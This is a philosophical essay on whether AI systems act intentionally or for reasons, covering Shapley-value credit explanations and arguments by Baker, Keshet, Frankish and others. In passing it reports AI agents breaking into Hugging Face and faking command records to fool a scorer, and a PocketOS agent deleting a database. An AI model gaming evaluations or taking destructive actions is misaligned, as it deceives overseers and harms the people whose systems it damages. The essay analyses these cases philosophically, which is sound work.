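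Some researchers think the wish to blame the chairman distorts people's judgement of what he did. Knobe suggested that moral considerations are part of how the concept of intentional action works. The philosopher Richard Holton offers a third explanation, that someone who knowingly breaks a norm does so intentionally, but someone who merely happens to comply with a norm doesn't comply intentionally. On Holton's view, we could say that the agents who knew the attack was out of bounds broke the rules intentionally, even though the rule-breaking was a side effect. If the wish to blame distorts our judgement, we should be more hesitant to say this.

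People may not judge machines in quite the same way. For *Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021), Michael Stuart and Markus Kneer had participants read about a human, an organisation or an AI-driven robot that knowingly risked causing serious harm. The harm occurred in only some versions. Participants attributed similar levels of recklessness and desire to cause harm to all three, and blamed them about equally. However, they blamed the robot less when the harm occurred than when it didn't, perhaps because they didn't want the people responsible for the robot to escape blame. Stuart and Kneer didn't ask whether the act was intentional, and their robot was fictional, so we can't assume that readers of news about real agents respond in the same way.

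Knobe's result doesn't undermine the conclusion that the agents entered Hugging Face intentionally. The harm in his chairman case was a side effect, but the break-in was a means to the agents' goal, and they would have needed it even if it had hurt nobody. His result matters more for claims that they intentionally broke the rules or harmed the company. It applies only loosely to the PocketOS deletion, because the chairman knew about the harm in advance, whereas the PocketOS agent wrote that it had expected to affect only staging.

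Investigators could reduce the influence of the outcome by showing reviewers a transcript that stops just before the harm and asking them what the agent was trying to do. They could also check for that influence by giving a second group the same transcript with a harmless ending and a third group the transcript with its real ending. If the third group judged the agent's purpose to be more deliberate, the difference would come from the harm, since everything the agent wrote and did beforehand would be the same. METR's investigators knew from the start how the attack had ended, and so did anyone who had read the news.

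## Whether explaining a credit decision gives the system's reasons

METR's investigators could read what the agents in the Hugging Face attack had written about their aims, but a model that scores loan applications only takes in facts about an applicant and outputs a number. The lender refuses the loan if the number is too low. To find out why it was low, lenders can use separate software that calculates how much each fact contributed. The software might report "missed payment: −0.20". Philosophers disagree about whether a line like that states the model's reason for the score.

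### How the software divides up a score

Suppose the model estimates how likely an applicant is to repay, and the average score is 0.60. An applicant called Dana gets 0.30. The software accounts for the difference like this:

| | Score |
|---|---|
| Average applicant | 0.60 |
| Dana's income | −0.15 |
| Her missed payment | −0.20 |
| Her length of employment | +0.05 |
| Dana's score | 0.30 |

Many of these programs use Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s to divide the winnings of a cooperative game fairly among the players. Here the players are the inputs. The software starts from the average score and enters Dana's facts into the model one at a time, recording how much each one changes the score. For the facts it hasn't entered yet, it uses other applicants' values and averages the resulting scores.

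The order can matter. Suppose that Dana's low income, revealed first, takes the score from 0.60 to 0.50, and that her missed payment, revealed first, takes it to 0.45. If the two effects were independent, revealing both would give 0.35. But this model scores the combination especially low, at 0.25. The missed payment therefore costs her 0.15 if the software reveals it before her income and 0.25 if it reveals it afterwards. To avoid favouring one order, the software averages over all of them:

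| Order of revealing | Income | Missed payment | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, payment, employment | −0.10 | −0.25 | +0.05 |
| Income, employment, payment | −0.10 | −0.25 | +0.05 |
| Payment, income, employment | −0.20 | −0.15 | +0.05 |
| Payment, employment, income | −0.20 | −0.15 | +0.05 |
| Employment, income, payment | −0.10 | −0.25 | +0.05 |
| Employment, payment, income | −0.20 | −0.15 | +0.05 |
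| Average | −0.15 | −0.20 | +0.05 |

In general, the contribution of input *i* out of *n* inputs is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set *S* of the other inputs, and *v*(*S*) is the average score when the model gets Dana's real values for the inputs in *S* and other people's values for the rest. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *i*. Three inputs have only six orders, but twenty have more than two quintillion, so in practice the software takes a sample or a mathematical shortcut.

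If the software replaces only Dana's payment record with other people's and keeps the rest of her application, her score averages 0.55, and a spotless record would presumably score a little higher. She could easily misread the figures by adding 0.20 to 0.30 and thinking she would have scored 0.50 without the missed payment. If the lender's cut-off were 0.53, she would then wrongly conclude that the missed payment hadn't affected the decision.

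The figures also depend on the comparison group. If the lender compares Dana only with approved applicants, who average 0.80, the software must explain a gap of 0.50 instead of 0.30. A lender may prefer to publish one comparison over another. *Explainable AI works but only when we don’t need it* (2023) describes a talk in which the computer scientist Ulrike von Luxburg distinguished cooperative settings, where everyone wants the most accurate explanation, from adversarial ones. Lending can be adversarial, because an applicant who knows exactly what determined the score could change just enough to get a different score.

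Researchers call an explanation method "post-hoc" when analysts apply it to a finished model. Not every model needs one. *Explainable AI as evidence of fair decisions* contrasts a credit model from the company FICO, which analysts can explain from the model itself, with CreditOptics, a neural network that needs a post-hoc method.

The software calculates Shapley values by running the credit model many times on altered applications, so the credit model is not explaining itself. A language model asked why it made a decision generates the explanation itself and may make it up. Shapley values can mislead, as Dana's do, but they are at least based on the credit model's outputs.

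### Beliefs and desires for a scoring model

People explain official decisions by citing beliefs and desires. For example, they say that a judge gave a lenient sentence because she believed the offender was remorseful and wanted to rehabilitate him, without describing what her neurons were doing. Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, argues that we should often accept the same kind of explanation for machines' decisions. He treats both people and neural networks as systems whose workings are too complex for anyone to follow. In his view, an explanation that has roughly the form of beliefs and desires and tracks the system's behaviour is often good enough for judging whether an automated decision is justified. It needn't be complete, or even describe the computation realistically.

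Zerilli builds on Dennett's intentional stance. A chess player treats the computer as wanting to win, and we could likewise say that the credit model wants to score applicants accurately and believes that people who have missed payments are less likely to repay.

Dana's example shows how such an explanation could fail Zerilli's own requirement that it track the model's behaviour. The model takes off 0.15 or 0.25 for her missed payment, depending on whether it has her income. For an applicant with a high income, a missed payment might make almost no difference. The explanation "It holds missed payments against people" would then be a poor guide to the model's other scores, even though every figure in Dana's table is correct. A lender would have to check the explanation against other applications before relying on it.

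*Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* also disputes Zerilli's comparison with people, denying that human and AI decisions are equally opaque. The word "regulative" refers to McGeer's idea that others can hold people to what they say about themselves. A loan officer who says she refuses people because of missed payments may apply that reason more consistently afterwards, but the credit model will give the same scores whatever anyone writes about it.

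Explaining a score is also different from justifying it. Kolarova and Schmude (2025), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, point out that people affected by a decision ask why it is right as well as how the system produced it. They argue that an answer has to connect the system's behaviour to goals or principles, which current tools aren't designed to do. Dana's table contains no goals, so someone has to add the desire for accuracy, and the lender could supply a respectable goal just as ministers can supply a respectable reason for a tax.

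### Reasons for the person who decides

Kevin Baum, Susanne Mantel, Eva Schmidt and Timo Speith argued in 2022 for reason-giving explanations for a different reader, the person who makes the final decision. In their example, a personnel manager called Herbert thinks an applicant called April is among the best three, but the system's list leaves her out. The system may be biased against Black women like April, or it may have detected that people with her qualifications soon leave for better jobs. Without an explanation, Herbert can't tell which, so his choice is arbitrary whether he follows the system or overrules it.

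The example, like Oedipus's case, depends on how the action is described. If Herbert follows a biased recommendation that he has good grounds to trust, he knows that he is rejecting April but not that he is discriminating against her. Baum and his colleagues conclude that he isn't responsible for the discrimination, in which case perhaps nobody is. If he knew the system's reasons, he could weigh them against his own and be responsible for the result. They want the explanation to give the system's motivating reasons, because a list of the facts that actually favour the recommendation would hide the system's mistakes.

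This is a good argument for telling Herbert what drove the recommendation, but it doesn't establish that the system had reasons. If the software reports that April's postcode counted heavily against her, Herbert can ask whether a postcode is a good reason to reject anyone. Because he does the weighing, the postcode only has to have influenced the output. Baum and his colleagues accept that other kinds of explanation could also work if the person interprets them properly. They prefer reasons because people already use them to settle disagreements.

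Schmidt, Baum and colleagues have since defended the stronger claim in *The Reasons of AI Systems*. They argue that it can be appropriate to explain a system's output by its practical reasons, which are reasons for doing something. They start from the premise that we use AI systems because they work so well for us. Schmidt presented the argument at Utrecht University's workshop *Opportunities and Limits of Artificial Moral Agents* (2026). In the workshop programme, they add that such explanations can be "genuine descriptions of what drives system outputs" and aren't just convenient fictions.

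One argument that AI systems act for reasons starts from their success. A system that makes good recommendations in thousands of new cases can't be doing it by luck, so it must be responding to features that really favour those recommendations. Those features both explain the output and count in its favour, which looks like acting for a good reason.

But we can't tell from a system's success which features it relies on. Anyone who judged the first CoinRun agent by its success would have wrongly concluded that it was pursuing the coin. A credit model could also do well by relying on something that merely tends to accompany missed payments. Nor does reliability in new cases show that a system has reasons, since a thermometer is reliable in new cases and has none.

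*Let's Talk AI with Eva Schmidt* (Schmidt and Steffen, 2025) records Schmidt's view that no existing system has a broad range of genuine mental abilities. She also thinks it plausible that current systems lack "two-way powers", such as a person's power to take the apple juice from an open fridge or leave it. A fragile glass lacks such a power because it just breaks when something strikes it. These views are compatible with her argument if a system can have reasons without having much of a mind. Glock's view that animals can have reasons by responding to facts might support that possibility, since the score responds to the fact that Dana missed a payment, but this kind of response may not be enough.

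### Who counts the missed payment against Dana?

In *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, Graff (2025) argues that explainable AI doesn't give a system's reasons on either of the main philosophical accounts of such explanations. On causal and dispositional accounts, such as Davidson's, a reason explanation cites states of the agent that produce the action or dispose the agent towards it. Graff objects that an agent's motivating reason involves a normative attitude, meaning that the agent takes something to count for or against what it does. He finds it unclear how an opaque model's internal states could amount to such an attitude.

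The credit model supports his view. Suppose a debt-advice charity uses the model to find people who might need help. Dana's missed payment now counts in favour of contacting her, but the model still computes 0.30 from the same inputs, with each input contributing the same amount. The missed payment counted against lending to her because of what the lender wanted.

A weaker claim could be that the missed payment was the model's reason for predicting that Dana won't repay, much as dark clouds are a reason to expect rain. Both the lender and the charity can use that prediction. But this would be a reason for a belief, and Schmidt and her co-authors make a claim about practical reasons. We would also still need to know what makes the payment evidence for the model, when the heat in a room isn't evidence for a thermometer.

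One possible answer is that treating a missed payment as evidence of risk depends on dispositions. A loan officer who treats it that way will disregard it if she learns that the bank's computer failed to send the money. The credit model has no input for that fact, so it still lowers the score. A system that responded to such corrections across many situations would come closer to treating the payment as evidence. Graff's causal objection therefore works well against the scoring model, but it doesn't prove that no machine could have the attitude he asks for.

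### What a brain scan leaves out

Suppose a brain scan shows activity that predicts which of two jobs a woman will take, and that this activity helps cause her choice. Researchers could correctly explain the choice by pointing to the activity. But her reason might be that the job is closer to home, and the scan might not reveal that.

Dana's table looks more like a statement of reasons than a scan does, because a loan officer might also cite a missed payment. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) asks whether AI explanations should be modelled on people's motivating reasons or on merely explanatory ones. The words "missed payment" come from a column heading in the lender's data, so the familiar wording is not enough to show that the table gives motivating reasons.

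The wording of a credit explanation does little to settle whether it gives the system's reasons, as we can see by applying the same method to people. In Nisbett and Wilson's study of shoppers choosing among identical stockings, a Shapley analysis of the choices would correctly attribute a large contribution to position, which no shopper gave as a reason.

The method can also fail to distinguish between different reasons. Suppose two loan officers make the same decisions on all the usual applications. One takes a missed payment as a sign of risk, and the other thinks that people who break promises don't deserve credit. An analysis of their decisions would give missed payments the same weight for both. We could tell the officers apart by asking them, or by giving them an applicant who has missed a payment but whose wealthy aunt has guaranteed the whole loan. The officer who cares about risk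 should approve it, and the other should still refuse. Shapley values can be evidence about a person's reasons, but those reasons include how the person sees the facts.

### Answering "why" on the model's behalf

On interpretive accounts, a reason explanation shows how a decision seemed good from the decision-maker's point of view, and it doesn't depend on finding the right inner cause. Graff infers that anyone who gives such an explanation must be able to answer further normative "why" questions accurately, and that the decision-maker must have concerns and beliefs we can recognise.

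The software can show that a missed payment lowered Dana's score, but not why a missed payment should count against her. The developers can say that people with missed payments repaid less often in the training data, and the lender can say that it wants its money back, but these are facts about the data and the lender. Anscombe's man at the pump could keep giving his own reasons, ending with world peace. Even Dennett's chess computer has more of a chain of reasons than the credit model, because we can say that it moved the knight to protect the queen and protected the queen in order to win.

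Suppose the lender replaces the credit model with a language model that reads Dana's whole application and recommends refusal. It can answer as many "why" questions as a loan officer could. It might answer that the missed payment suggests a risk of default and that it wants to protect the lender from losses. It can also take in Dana's explanation that the bank's computer was at fault. Graff's objection to scoring models and the software that explains them doesn't automatically apply to this system.

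But Graff requires the answers to be accurate, and a fluent answer may be inaccurate. Claude 3.5 Haiku said it had carried the one, but researchers found no sign that it had. The lender would have to check the answers against the system's behaviour. It could delete the missed payment and see whether the recommendation changes. It could also add that an insurer will cover any loss, and a system concerned only with losses should then stop objecting. Each test would need a control, as the C-4 prompt did. If the model's answers kept predicting the results, it would have recognisable concerns and could describe them accurately, and the interpretive objection would be much weaker. Someone with Davidson's view could still ask whether those concerns had caused the recommendation.

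Another of Graff's arguments might seem to apply here. In his doctoral thesis, *Decision-makers without Reasons*, he says that AI systems have no moral reasons because they don't share our "form of life", a phrase from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. Utrecht University's *PhD defence Joris Graff* explains that people can make moral choices because they belong to a community whose members learn from each other and hold each other responsible. In *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, Muhammad applies a related standard from the philosopher Robert Brandom to a single answer from Claude Sonnet. On this standard, people who give a reason take on commitments. They can lose the right to what they said if it conflicts with something else they accept, and they are bound by how they repair or withdraw it. Most of the models in Wu's experiments gave way as soon as a user objected, so they would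 do badly by this standard.

Those conditions seem too demanding for motivating reasons. A small child who hides a broken cup to avoid a scolding has a reason for hiding it, even though no one can yet hold her to a consistent set of commitments. Graff's form-of-life argument is about moral reasons, which a child that young may not have. So even if exclusion from the moral community prevents a language model from having moral reasons, it might still have had a reason to recommend refusing Dana.

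A lender could also keep the credit model and have a language model turn the Shapley values into a letter. The letter might say, "We were concerned that your missed payment showed a lack of commitment." If Dana wrote back, the language model could answer her questions on the credit model's behalf. Its answers might accurately describe the lender's concerns if the lender had specified them. But any concerns it attributed to the credit model would be invented, even if they fitted the Shapley values. Graff worries that talk of reasons creates false expectations and may lead people to rely on these systems too much, and *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) warns that explanations may cause harm. Malle's finding about reasons and causes adds to the worry, because a letter full of reasons would make the score look like a considered judgement.

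Graff thinks that what the software provides is better described as causal explanation, but Buijsman, in *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics*, interprets such explanations in non-causal terms. The non-causal reading has some appeal, because a score follows from its inputs much as a total follows from the figures in a column. Páez argues that what researchers in the field now call explainability has little in common with scientific explanation as philosophers have traditionally understood it.

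The lender can write an honest letter even if philosophers disagree about whether the system has reasons. It can tell Dana that her missed payment lowered her score more than anything else, and that it refuses loans to applicants below a certain score because too many of those loans go unpaid. The first statement describes how the model behaves, and the second gives the lender's own reason. Dana can challenge either one, by showing that the payment record is wrong or by arguing that the policy is unfair.

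## Whether a chatbot's reply can be an intentional action at all

Some philosophers argue that nothing a language model writes is an intentional action, however well the model answers "why" questions. Their arguments don't depend on the details of any incident, so we can examine them with a simple case. Suppose a visitor outside a museum asks a chatbot how to walk to the railway station. It replies, "Go down Mill Street and turn left at the bank. The station is straight ahead."

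If a passer-by had said this, we would call it intentional under several descriptions, such as "answering a question", "giving directions" and "helping someone catch a train". She might also have sent the visitor past a bakery without intending to. We have to ask whether the chatbot's reply is intentional under any description.

In *Do Robots Act for Reasons?*, Sandis (2021) points out that a machine's programming and its surroundings at the time can explain its behaviour. The chatbot's training and the visitor's question explain its reply in this way. Sandis asks whether robots can also act for motivating reasons, considerations they themselves take to favour what they do. The chatbot's motivating reason might be that the visitor needs to know the way. Graff doubted that a scoring model could take a consideration to favour what it does. The arguments below concern systems that can at least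 put such a consideration into words.

### Thinking of oneself as "I"

The philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker argued in "Why Computers Can't Act" (1981) that no machine can act. Berkich (2018), in *Machine Intentions*, sets out her argument in four steps:

1. An agent must be able to form intentions.
2. To form intentions, it must have an irreducible first-person perspective.
3. Machines lack an irreducible first-person perspective.
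4. So machines are not agents.

Baker took the second step from Hector-Neri Castañeda, who held that to intend something is to think "I shall do it" and endorse the thought. No description can replace the "I" in that thought. Oedipus, for example, wants to find the killer of Laius but doesn't know that he is the killer himself. Baker's third step was that no amount of third-person information amounts to first-person knowledge. The visitor could study a perfect map of the town and still not know which street she was standing in. Baker thought that a program has only the kind of facts a map contains, which it transforms according to rules. On her view, a chatbot that prints the word "I" doesn't refer to itself as a person does.

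Berkich replies that the second step is too strict a requirement even for people. A caveman who had to think "I shall climb this tree" before escaping a sabre-toothed tiger might not reach the tree in time. Davidson's account requires only a desire and a matching belief that cause the action in the right way. The belief has to be about the agent's own action, but the agent needn't think of itself as "I".

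Berkich also thinks Baker's idea of programming was too narrow. She treated every machine like a toy car that follows a route cut into a plastic disk, but machines can gather information that no programmer gave them. Mission control told the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity where to go, and the rovers mapped the ground and compared possible routes themselves. Berkich calls this intention-formation "of the crudest sort", and admits that someone would still have to show that a machine can have beliefs and desires.

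Baker later distinguished a robust first-person perspective, which only persons have, from a rudimentary one. A dog that digs up a bone it buried reasons from its own point of view without any concept of itself. The distinction greatly weakens her original argument, because the dog is surely digging on purpose.

It is doubtful that a chatbot has even the kind of perspective a dog has. A dog is at the centre of the world it moves in, but a chatbot has no location in the world it describes. Some models do treat their own side of a conversation differently from the rest. Gemma changed an answer less often when the experimenters presented it as Gemma's own, and Opus 4.1 usually disowned a word that Lindsey had forced into its reply. This is only weak evidence of a point of view, since a secretary taking minutes also keeps track of who said what.

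### Whether the reply tells the visitor anything

Baker concluded that computers can't make assertions, ask questions or promise anything, because these are all intentional actions. The same idea supports an argument that language models don't speak, because speaking is a kind of acting, acting requires intentions, and language models have none. On this view, a visitor who asks a chatbot the way to the station reads directions that nobody has given her. If a tortoise's tracks in the sand happened to spell out the same directions, the tortoise wouldn't have told her the way either.

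The chatbot differs from the tortoise in more than accuracy. If the visitor adds that she can't manage steps, the chatbot will probably change its directions to suit her, while the tortoise's tracks will stay the same. But this doesn't refute the argument, because a satellite navigation system also adjusts its route, and few people would say that it intends to help.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) draw a stronger conclusion in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They argue that words have literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind them, and that language models can't plausibly have those intentions. If they are right, "turn left at the bank" means nothing when a chatbot produces it, even though the visitor can follow it to the station. Their claim concerns whether the output is about anything, as well as whether producing it is an action. Whether the visitor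 should rely on the directions is a separate question. Mallory (2023) notes in *Fictionalism about Chatbots* that it may sometimes be better to trust a bot's output than another person's word.

Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, report that Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever reason in the opposite direction, inferring that language models have beliefs and desires because the models can answer questions and make suggestions. Both sides connect real answering with having a mind, but Cappelen and Dever start from the conviction that the chatbot answers the visitor, while their opponents start from the conviction that it has no intentions. Pointing to the reply can't settle this disagreement, so both sides need other evidence of intention.

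Some defenders of the argument from speech propose a test. If the passer-by sends the visitor the wrong way, we can ask whether she did it by mistake or deliberately. They say we can't ask this about the chatbot, because it can only have malfunctioned. This argument was more convincing when chatbots could only chat. Agents in the Hugging Face attack faked records of their commands to fool a scorer, and METR had good reason to treat this differently from an ordinary error.

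Defenders can reply that the goal wasn't the agents' own, since OpenAI had given them the test. A version of the argument based on Kant centres on this point. On this view, a watch gets its purpose from its maker, whereas even a single cell works to keep itself alive. People who hold this view may accept that a language model organises itself during training in ways no watch does, and that some later machine might set its own goals.

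Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, also start from what living things do. They set three conditions for autonomous agency:

- An agent produces and maintains itself by its own activity. ChatGPT doesn't, and its activity doesn't even directly affect it.
- An agent generates its own norms or goals, which ChatGPT also fails to do.
- An agent is the source of its interaction with its surroundings. ChatGPT fails this condition only in part.

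They call ChatGPT an "interlocutor automaton" and "a library-that-talks". Whether the visitor reaches the station makes no difference to it.

These differences between chatbots and living things are real, but they may not be what makes an action intentional. A clerk at an information desk gives directions on purpose, even though she does it because her employer told her to. Unlike the chatbot, she has goals of her own, such as earning a living, that explain why she does what her employer wants. That difference may be a reason not to blame or thank the chatbot, but it doesn't by itself show that a goal must be chosen to be pursued intentionally. Facal (2026), in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, reports that the philosopher Jeff Sebo made a similar point at a symposium in Montreal, warning against holding AI to stricter standards than people, whose goals also depend on biology and upbringing.

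### Sampling and choosing

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, bases his case on how language models work. He argues as follows:

1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that can make commitments.
2. Such an agent needs intrinsic intentionality and the capacity to regard its actions as its own.
3. This kind of agency is free will, in the sense that matters for responsibility.
4. Language models lack intrinsic intentionality and can't regard their actions as their own.
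5. So language models are not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

Something has "intrinsic intentionality" if it is about something without depending on an outside interpreter. A thermometer's reading of 22°C lacks this, because it is about the room only to the people who read it.

Keshet supports the fourth step mainly by pointing out that a program picks each token by sampling from the model's probabilities, so the visitor might get slightly different directions if she asked again. He says this variation is randomness, not choice, because the system doesn't weigh alternatives or commit itself to one.

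He is right that randomness isn't choice, but if the chatbot makes a choice, the place to look for it is the computation that sets the probabilities, not the sampling. Developers can remove the randomness by setting the program to pick the most probable token every time, and nobody would think that this turned the reply into an intentional action. If "left" was far more probable than "right" after "turn", what matters is the computation that made it so. Sampling only explains why a model sometimes produces a less likely word, much as a slip of the tongue explains why a person does.

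Being able to describe a chatbot's mechanism without mentioning intention also doesn't rule intention out. A physiologist could describe every nerve cell involved in the passer-by's reply without mentioning the station. Keshet accepts that intrinsic intentionality may be physically realised, so he needs to explain why a chatbot's mechanism can't realise it. He appeals to John Searle's argument that manipulating symbols by rules isn't enough for understanding, and to Stevan Harnad's question of how symbols defined only by other symbols could acquire meaning.

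Goldstein and Levinstein think this kind of objection fails. One of their examples is a network that researchers trained only on lists of moves in Othello, with no description of the board or the rules. The researchers could then tell from the network's internal activity whether each of the 64 squares held a black piece, a white piece or no piece, with an error rate of 1.7%. So a network can learn to represent a board by predicting symbols. Keshet could accept this and still deny that the board means anything to the network.

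His account of training also omits that developers sample replies from models during the later training that uses annotators' preferences. He writes that models learn to predict human text and that developers use sampling only after training. If chatbots give usable directions, that is partly because training on preferences favoured useful replies, and not only because of statistical patterns in human writing.

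Keshet accepts that a system whose behaviour is fully caused could still be free if it responded to reasons. He denies that language models do so, because statistical correlations govern their output. But a statistical process can respond to reasons, at least in the sense that its output changes when the reasons change. If the visitor mentions that Mill Street is closed and the chatbot suggests another street, the closure has affected the reply as it should. In the locked-file experiment, changing the facts changed a model's written reasoning, which then changed its command. Keshet would say that the model still doesn't recognise the facts as reasons. He may be right, but he then has to explain what recognising them would involve. His description of the mechanism doesn't explain this, so on this point it describes the chatbot at another level without ruling out intention.

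His point about commitment is stronger. If the passer-by realises that she said "left" when she meant "right", she may run after the visitor. The chatbot won't, because its computation stops once the reply is complete. Keshet adds that a model may argue for keeping promises in one conversation and justify breaking them in another, without being able to reconcile the two. Developers could partly fix this by giving the system a memory, but the system would still have to treat its earlier statements as binding, which most of Wu's models didn't do.

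This is a good reason not to hold a chatbot morally responsible, and Keshet concludes only that. The chatbot may still have given the directions intentionally. Baker's dog digs for its bone on purpose, though nobody holds it morally responsible for the damage to the flower bed.

### A player with only one aim

In *What are large language models doing?*, Frankish (2024) argues that a chatbot's reply is intentional under only one description. He follows Dennett in crediting a system with beliefs and desires if doing so helps us predict its behavior. He chooses this approach to give language models the benefit of the doubt.

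Frankish asked an early version of ChatGPT where the novelist Balzac got married, and it said Berdychiv, a town in Ukraine. He then asked whether Balzac was in Rome on his wedding day, where the bride was that day, and where a fan called Sally should go to see the town where he married. The answers were consistent with the first one. Frankish thinks we could have predicted them only by assuming that the system believed Balzac was married in Berdychiv. In another trial it said Paris, but he still concludes that such systems have a great many beliefs.

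An intentional action also requires a desire. Frankish sees no reason to think that a chatbot wants to inform or help anyone. Dennett asks what a system ought to want, given its needs, but a language model has no needs. Frankish therefore suggests that it has a single basic desire, to play what he calls the chat game. The player receives text and has to respond as a cooperative speaker would, with something informative, truthful, relevant and clear.

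If Frankish is right, the chatbot intentionally makes a move in the chat game when it answers the visitor, but it doesn't advise her. He says that language models don't warn people or apologise either. The PocketOS agent's self-reproach would then have been another appropriate reply, made without any wish to make amends.

The argument from needs isn't convincing by itself, because Frankish says that a chess computer wants to play chess even though it has no needs. Economy does support his view. We shouldn't credit a system with more desires than we need to predict its behavior, and for a chatbot, the desire to play the chat game seems to be enough.

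Frankish's explanation is hard to improve on. Suppose the visitor says that a friend is already driving her to the station, and the chatbot stops giving walking directions. Ward and colleagues would count this as evidence that the chatbot had intended to get her there, as they did with GPT-4's medical advice. Frankish can reply that a good player of the chat game would also stop, because walking directions are no longer relevant. As long as the system only talks, a wish to help and a wish to reply appropriately lead to nearly the same behaviour.

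Frankish says that we credit people with more desires than the chat game requires because their speech is connected with so much else that they do. Agents with tools also do things besides talking. If we had assumed only that they wanted to give cooperative replies, we couldn't have predicted that hundreds of them would attack Hugging Face. We would also have had to assume that they wanted to find out about the scorer. By Frankish's standard, then, those agents had more aims than the chatbot that directs the visitor to the station.

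### Having goals because they explain the behaviour

Frankish's approach is a form of interpretationism. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, define this roughly as the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if its behaviour is well explained by supposing that it has them and is rational. They stress that, on this view, very simple creatures can have intentions, and having them doesn't require consciousness. They argue that certain things models write should make anyone who gives interpretationism some credence more confident that models have intentions, though they don't claim that interpretationism is correct.

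Goldstein and Levinstein think there is strong evidence that language models represent the world, but they are more cautious about whether the models have desires and intentions. They say the crucial question about goals is whether a model's outputs are stable enough to be best explained as promoting a goal. They find some support for this in how models behave in games, but don't consider it decisive.

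We could check for this stability in the visitor's case by asking for directions many times, in different words and languages and from different starting points. If the routes kept leading to the station, and avoided stairs for someone in a wheelchair, the goal of getting her there would explain a great deal. That goal would explain much less if an irrelevant remark about the weather sent her to the harbour. Consistent routes to the station would still be compatible with the chat game, so they would be stronger evidence that the chatbot has some goal than that it wishes to help.

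Keshet objects that treating a system as if it had beliefs is only a way of predicting it. An interpretationist will answer that a person's beliefs are no more than this either. More chatbot replies cannot settle the dispute, because the two sides disagree about what the replies could prove.

In *Agency in Humans and AI*, a working paper updated in July 2026, Chai and Railton (2025) describe agency as a profile of seven capacities instead of giving a yes-or-no answer. The capacities are representing the world, having goals, forming expectations, making decisions, planning, learning from results, and doing all this without outside control. A sponge larva that swims towards light and a robot vacuum cleaner both rank low on these capacities. Early versions of ChatGPT only reacted to prompts, whereas an agent asked to buy a cinema ticket might look up films and reviews, consider the user's tastes,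 and make the purchase. People still set the final goals of most such systems, but the systems work out the steps.

This fits the difference between the chatbot and the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but a high profile doesn't determine whether a system acts intentionally. Sebo's talk, as Facal reports it, distinguishes three levels of agency. Minimal agency is flexible, goal-directed behaviour. Intentional agency adds beliefs, desires and intentions, and rational agency adds the ability to reflect on them and revise them for reasons. Baker's original argument and Keshet's both require something like rational agency. But people and other animals do many things on purpose without reflecting in this way, so the intentional level is the relevant one for the visitor's directions.

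Participants at the symposium disagreed about whether AI systems meet the threshold for agency. Hattiangadi said that language models have no beliefs, desires or intentions and only reproduce patterns in language. Dominic Martin, who works on ethics, thought that the threshold may be lower than people assume. In his view, an agent must represent parts of the world, have goals or preferences, and act in light of both.

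### Whose intention it would be

If the reply was intentional, something or someone must have intended it. The obvious candidate is the language model, but "the language model" can mean several things. Frankish notes that GPT-4 as an abstract design can't cause anything, so he takes the agent to be a physical copy running on a server. He allows that it might be better to treat that copy's short-lived activity in a single chat as the agent.

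If anything wants this visitor to reach the station, it is the model as it runs in her conversation. The same copy may be talking with many other people, and one of them may have told it to play a guide who misleads tourists. It would then send that person away from the station while sending our visitor towards it. So we can't say that the copy as a whole wants people to reach the station, and any aim it has in every conversation must be as general as playing the chat game.

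Murray Shanahan, a researcher at Imperial College London, has suggested thinking of chatbots as playing characters, usually a helpful assistant. We might then say that the assistant wants the visitor to catch her train, as Iago wants to ruin Othello. An audience doesn't conclude that the actor playing Iago wants to ruin anyone. The actor does have aims of his own, such as giving a good performance, but it is unclear whether a language model has any aims apart from its character's. An interpretationist could say that if the character's aims reliably predict the replies, the system really has those aims for as long as it keeps playing the character.

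Role play also matters less once a system has tools. An agent playing a careful engineer can really delete a database, whereas an actor only pretends to stab someone. Calling the agent's behaviour a performance may explain why its apology sounded like an engineer's, but it doesn't explain why the agent ran the command.

In the PocketOS case, the system that acted included the model, Cursor's instructions, the record of the task and the tools. Part of what guides such a system is in the record rather than in the model's network. If someone had replaced the model halfway through, the new one could have read the plan in the record and carried it out. Chai and Railton say that no one has yet solved the problem of how to understand an AI agent's "self" and its unity. Investigators can still make progress by treating the whole system as the agent and finding out which parts affect what it does.

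The intention might instead belong to people. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* argues that a language model's outputs can have meaning and be true or false, and its subtitle points to "design intention". The chatbot's developers intentionally provided a service that gives directions, but they didn't intentionally send this visitor down Mill Street. They may be in a similar position to a town council that puts up a sign to the station, intending to direct strangers it will never meet. But the council decided which way the arrow should point, while nobody at the chatbot company decided on "left at the bank" or knew that the visitor had asked. If we asked the developers Anscombe's question about this reply, they could say that they didn't know about it.

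The visitor has an intention too, which is to find the station. Sometimes a chatbot helps form a user's intention. If she had asked how to spend the afternoon and it had suggested a trip to the coast, her plan to take the train would have come partly from the exchange. Barandiaran and Almendros call forms of agency that a person and a language model produce together "midtended".

Nothing suggests that any of the people involved in the PocketOS case intended to delete the database. If the system couldn't intend anything either, nobody deleted it on purpose, though people could still be responsible for the deletion. Keshet assigns responsibility for language models to the people and institutions that design, deploy and use them.

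### What the chatbot's own explanation would count for

Suppose the visitor asks the chatbot why it sent her down Mill Street, and it replies that this is the shortest way. The positions above imply different things about this answer.

| Position | How self-explanation bears on intention | What the answer about the shortest way is worth |
|---|---|---|
| Baker's original argument | An agent must be able to think of its action as its own, which is also what a sincere explanation needs | Nothing, since a machine's "I" doesn't express such a thought |
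| Hattiangadi and Schoubye | The answer would need intentions behind it to mean anything | Nothing as testimony, because the words have no literal meaning |
| Keshet | A responsible agent must be able to endorse, revise and answer for what it does | Nothing unless the system is bound by what it says |
| Barandiaran and Almendros | Irrelevant, since agency depends on how a system maintains itself and sets its goals | Nothing |
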